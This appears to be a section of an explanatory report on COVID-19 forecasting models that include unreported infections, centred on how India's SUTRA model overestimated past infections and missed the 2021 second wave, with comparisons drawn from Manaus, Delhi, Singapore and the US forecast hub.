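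### How SUTRA works

After the committee's work ended, Vidyasagar and two other members developed SUTRA, short for "Susceptible, Undetected, Tested (positive), and Removed Approach". In *SUTRA*, Agrawal, Kanitkar and Vidyasagar (2021) divide infected people by whether they have tested positive rather than by symptoms, because contact tracing also finds people without symptoms. They assume that people who test positive isolate and infect nobody, so undetected people cause all new infections.

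SUTRA also has a parameter called reach, the share of the population that the virus can get to. It starts near zero and rises as the virus spreads to new regions and into sheltered groups, such as residents of gated communities. Leaving out a small correction, the model's main equation is

new reported cases per day = contact rate × active reported cases × (1 − total reported cases / ceiling)

ceiling = ascertainment rate × reach × population

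The contact rate is roughly the number of people one undetected person infects per day when everyone around them is susceptible. Active cases are people who have tested positive and have not yet recovered or died.

Agrawal and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary SIR model with the ceiling in place of the population. As long as the parameters stay constant, a forecaster could fit the contact rate and the ceiling to reported cases and get the same forecast without estimating unreported infections. The ascertainment rate affects only the forecaster's conclusions about immunity and how far the virus has spread.

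For India in early 2021, Agrawal and colleagues estimated 74 infections per reported case and a reach of 97%. Together, these estimates give a ceiling of about 18 million reported cases. The table compares this with a lower estimate of 35 infections per case.

| Infections per reported case | Reach | Ceiling on reported cases | Indians infected by 27 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 97% | 18 million | 57% |
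| 35 | 46% | 18 million | 27% |

Both rows give the same case forecast. But with 74 infections per case, the virus has reached almost the whole country and more than half of the population is immune. With 35, more than half of the population has not yet been reached by the virus, and a new wave could start there.

Agrawal and colleagues could not choose between such combinations from case counts alone, so they set the starting ascertainment rate using a national antibody survey from May and June 2020. They concluded that close to 60% of Indians were immune, that the country had reached herd immunity and that another peak was "very unlikely".

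### The second wave

By mid-April 2021, India was reporting twice as many cases a day as at its September 2020 peak, according to IHME's *COVID-19 Results Briefing* (2021). The table shows how the SUTRA team's forecasts changed.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Late February 2021 | About 500,000 more cases over ten weeks |
| 2 April | Daily cases peak in mid-April |
| 23 April | Active cases peak at 3.3–3.5 million on 11–15 May |
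| 26 April | Active cases peak at 3.8–4.8 million on 14–18 May; daily cases peak at 440,000 on 4–8 May |

The February figure comes from an interview with Manindra Agrawal, which The Wire describes in *After Centre Ignored INSACOG Warning, Surge Undoes ‘Supermodel’ Predictions*. According to Udayavani's *India’s COVID-19 graph may peak at 33-35 lakh active cases* (2021), India reported 332,730 cases on 23 April alone, two thirds of the number Agrawal had expected over ten weeks.

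The forecast in Udayavani's *COVID-19 second wave in India may peak by mid-April, say scientists* (2021) was also far off. It was right that a wave had begun, but wrong about how large it would become. The team had expected a peak of more than 100,000 cases a day, according to Money9. Kashmir Despatch quotes Vidyasagar as saying "We were wrong" about a forecast of 150,000 a day.

Rediff (2021) reported on 26 April that the team had revised its forecast again, and Greater Kashmir gives the new figures. This time the team predicted the date of the peak correctly, but only one to two weeks ahead. Daily cases peaked in early May, at a little over 400,000.

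People disagreed about how much the earlier forecasts influenced the government. An unnamed official called SUTRA's input important but "not unique or determining", according to The Hindu's *Government-backed model to predict pandemic rise and ebb lacks foresight*. Vidyasagar said the modellers gave the government informal input from early March and formal input on 2 April, Madhyamam reports. On 2 April, the team was still publicly forecasting that the wave would peak within about two weeks.

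### Why SUTRA missed it

In May 2021, Agrawal, Kanitkar and Vidyasagar said they could not have predicted the wave's exact course because the virus's transmissibility had changed, according to IndBiz's *Indian scientists explain limitations of mathematical model to predict trajectory of Covid-19*. That change explains why cases started to rise. Vidyasagar estimated that the contact rate rose from 0.23 to 0.39 a day in March, as Delta spread and people stopped taking precautions.

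In late January, India was at 59% of its ceiling in SUTRA's equation. With the contact rate of 0.18 that Agrawal and colleagues had fitted, the equation gives about 7 new reported cases a day for every 100 active cases, while about 9 people recover, so active cases would shrink. With a contact rate of 0.39, it gives about 16 new cases a day, and active cases would double in about ten days. Delta and more contact between people could therefore have started a wave even if nearly 60% of Indians had been immune.

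Agrawal and colleagues had calculated that at a higher contact rate, cases would not peak until the official total had grown from 10.7 million to 12.9 million. They dismissed this risk because the contact rate had appeared stable at a lower level.

But a higher contact rate cannot explain the wave's size. By late June 2021 India had reported 21,185 cases per million people, or about 29 million cases, far above the ceiling of 18 million. At 74 infections per case, those cases would mean more than 2 billion infections in a country of 1.38 billion people.

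Better testing could have raised the maximum number of reported cases, but it is much more likely that the January estimate was too high. If 57% of Indians had already been infected, fewer than 600 million people were left. Even if all of them later caught the virus, and nobody was reinfected, the 18.5 million cases reported after January would represent at most about 32 infections each. The team used higher ratios, 33 and 37 infections per case, for its later third-wave scenarios.

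The Wire reports that Agrawal thought the survey used to set the ascertainment rate may have been misleading. The survey found that 0.73% of Indians had been exposed to the virus, and he believed the true share was much lower. That is plausible, because false positives distort the result most when so few people have been infected. But the August survey, in which about 7% tested positive, was much less vulnerable to false positives, and it had already shown a large gap between the committee's model and the data.

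Gautam Menon, a professor of physics and biology at Ashoka University, was surprised that the modellers blamed the survey. Menon told Varshney in *‘SUTRA modellers’ claim of India reaching herd immunity last September was wrong’* that the national surveys had shown that far fewer than 60% of Indians had been infected. Surveys in cities may have given a different impression, because the virus had probably spread less in rural areas. Menon also criticized SUTRA for treating the population as uniform and for making long-term predictions with too little attention to uncertainty.

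Menon agreed that nobody could have predicted the new variant, but thought the team should have modelled different scenarios once Indian cases began to rise unusually fast, because variants had already changed the epidemic in Britain and Brazil. Menon's own model put the peak in mid-May, give or take two to three weeks.

Vidyasagar also blamed complacency, late sequencing of virus samples and a lack of vaccines, and thought India could have made the wave less severe but not avoided it. These explanations are compatible with the model's errors, because the change in transmission mainly explains why the wave began, and the overestimate of past infections helps explain why the team expected it to be small.

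### A similar problem in Manaus

Manaus, Brazil, also shows how a high estimate of past infections can be falsely reassuring. By one estimate, 76% of residents had been infected, yet the city had a severe second wave in early 2021. Kadelka and colleagues later corrected this estimate to 47.6%.

The difference matters a great deal in an SIR model. If past infection gives full immunity and R₀ is 2.5, the reproduction number is

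2.5 × (1 − 0.76) = 0.6

with the first estimate, so infections fall. With 47.6% infected, it is 1.3 and infections grow. A new wave would require an R₀ above 4.2 if 76% were immune, but only above 1.9 if 47.6% were.

A more contagious variant, reinfections or uneven mixing could also produce a second wave after many people have been infected, so the wave does not prove that the lower estimate is right. But a forecaster who used 76% without allowing for these possibilities would have concluded that a large wave was nearly impossible.

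### Checking the estimate in Delhi

A compartmental model of Delhi from mid-2020 was consistent with an antibody survey. It extended the SEIR model by dividing infected people into those who were not tested, those who tested positive, and those who got a false negative. Unreported infections were the untested people plus the false negatives.

The modellers fitted it to case data from 15 March to 30 June, using seven periods with different transmission and testing rates. The table compares its estimates for 10 July with the official count and the survey.

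| Delhi up to 10 July 2020 | Infections | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Official count | 109,140 | 3,300 |
| Model, if tests detect every infection | 4.2 million | 28,499 |
| Model, if tests detect 85% of infections | 4.8 million | 33,165 |
| Estimates from the antibody survey | 4.4–4.6 million | not estimated |

The model estimated 34 to 53 infections per reported case, depending on the assumed accuracy of the tests. Assuming a lower accuracy raised the estimate, because more of the people who tested negative would have had the virus.

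The survey tested 21,387 people between 27 June and 10 July, and 22.86% had antibodies. After correcting for errors in the swab and antibody tests, the modellers estimated 30 to 42 infections per reported case. This range overlaps the model's, which is good evidence that the model was roughly right about the number of past infections. The comparison was not exact, because the survey's organizers had not published its full design or the accuracy of their antibody test.

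The model implied that Delhi had missed about 90% of its COVID-19 deaths, but this estimate is harder to check because the modellers had no independent count of deaths.

Agreement with the survey did not test the model's case forecasts either, because the survey measured infections that had already happened. Predicting August's cases would also have required knowing how transmission and testing would change that month.

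### A good fit to past cases

Several other studies tested models that included unreported infections mainly by how well they fitted past data. Fitting past data is much easier than forecasting, especially if the modeller can keep changing the parameters.

Agrawal and colleagues report that the SUTRA model closely fit data from 25 countries and 28 Indian states, with an R² that was rarely below 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). But whenever the data began to depart from the fitted line, they started a new phase with new parameters. India needed seven phases between March and December 2020, and the United States needed ten. A model with this much freedom can closely fit several past waves, but a forecaster has to predict when the next phase will begin and what its parameters will be.

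In a June 2021 version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues write that predictions "closely match the actually observed outcomes". The last Indian phase in their table began on 23 December 2020, before the second wave, so the table does not show how well their model would have predicted that wave.

Saikia, Bora and Bora (2024), in *Counting the uncounted*, added an undetected group to an SEIR model and used a physics-informed neural network to fit it to both the first and second waves, for India as a whole and for the 20 worst-affected states. The resulting ratio of undetected to detected infections was an estimate from past data, not a forecast.

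Trejo and Hengartner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, applied their modified SIR model to past case counts from the United States and seven Latin American countries. The model estimates both the transmission rate and the share of infections that are reported at the same time, according to *Capturing hidden data for asymptomatic COVID-19 cases provides a better pandemic picture* (Ambrosiano, 2022). They warned that ignoring unreported infections can make an epidemic seem under control too early. India shows that overestimating them can lead to the same mistake, by making the population look more immune than it is.

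### Two models of Singapore

*Accounting for the role of asymptomatic patients in understanding the dynamics* (Liew, Ghosh and Chakraborty, 2022) compared models with and without asymptomatic infections, using Singapore's case counts from 23 January to 6 April 2020. The researchers increased the official counts to allow for three assumed levels of under-reporting. For each level, they tried 1,500 transmission rates and kept the one that best fitted the increased counts.

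The table compares each model's total on 6 April with the 1,375 cases that Singapore had officially reported.

| Assumed under-reporting | Without asymptomatic infections | With asymptomatic infections |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% below | 13% below |
| 40% | 40% above | 24% above |
| 60% | 124% above | 102% above |

Liew and colleagues take the higher totals as evidence that Singapore had missed cases. This reasoning is circular, because they added the missing cases to the data before fitting the models. Singapore probably did miss many cases, though, and an antibody study they cite estimated that testing had missed 62% of infections.

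The results also do not show which model was better at forecasting, because Liew and colleagues did not fit the models to an early period and then test them on later cases. When they fitted the model with asymptomatic infections to the unadjusted counts, its total on 6 April was about 35% too low, even though the data used for fitting included that date.

Even a large difference in accuracy would have been hard to attribute to asymptomatic infections, because the models differed in other ways that could have affected the results. The simpler model kept the transmission rate constant, while the model with asymptomatic infections reduced it by 5% on 7 February and again on 26 March to represent government measures. In the second model, people could also spread the virus before symptoms began, and those with symptoms went to hospital 2.66 times as fast. Liew and colleagues based that factor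 on Singapore's numbers of doctors, nurses and hospital beds compared with world averages.

### Why the US hub cannot isolate the effect

The US forecast hub scored real forecasts, but its teams also differed in too many ways to show the effect of modeling unreported infections. Columbia University's CU-select, which came from the research group behind Li and colleagues' model of reported and unreported infections, beat the baseline, but its data or fitting methods could explain that. LNQ-ens1, which relied on machine learning, beat the baseline too.

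Any benefit is also hard to detect because the hub's forecasts cover only one to four weeks. In the earlier example of a region with a million people, changing the ascertainment rate from a half to a tenth lowered the four-week forecast by only about 15%. The difference would be smaller early in an epidemic, when few people are immune at either rate.

A more informative test would be to run the same model with and without unreported infections, changing nothing else, as Rahmandad and colleagues did for behavioural feedback.

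In Korolev's comparison for California, assuming that all infections were reported raised projected deaths about fourfold, which is a good reason to include unreported infections in a long-range projection. But both projections kept behaviour fixed, so they do not show which version would have forecast weekly cases better.

In *Joint Modeling of Two Stochastic Processes, with Application to Learning Hospitalization Dynamics*, Peng, Dean and colleagues (2026) ran one model under several assumed reporting rates, using wastewater and hospital data from Ottawa. The estimated patterns of infection and of hospitalization risk by variant remained coherent across these rates. This helps show how sensitive those estimates are to under-reporting, but the study did not compare forecasts of reported cases.

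A test of past forecasts would also have to use the ascertainment rate (the share of infections that were reported) that modellers estimated at the time. For India in January 2021, SUTRA's estimate was one infection in 74. Using one in 35 instead would make the model look better at forecasting the second wave, but the team adopted that rate only later.
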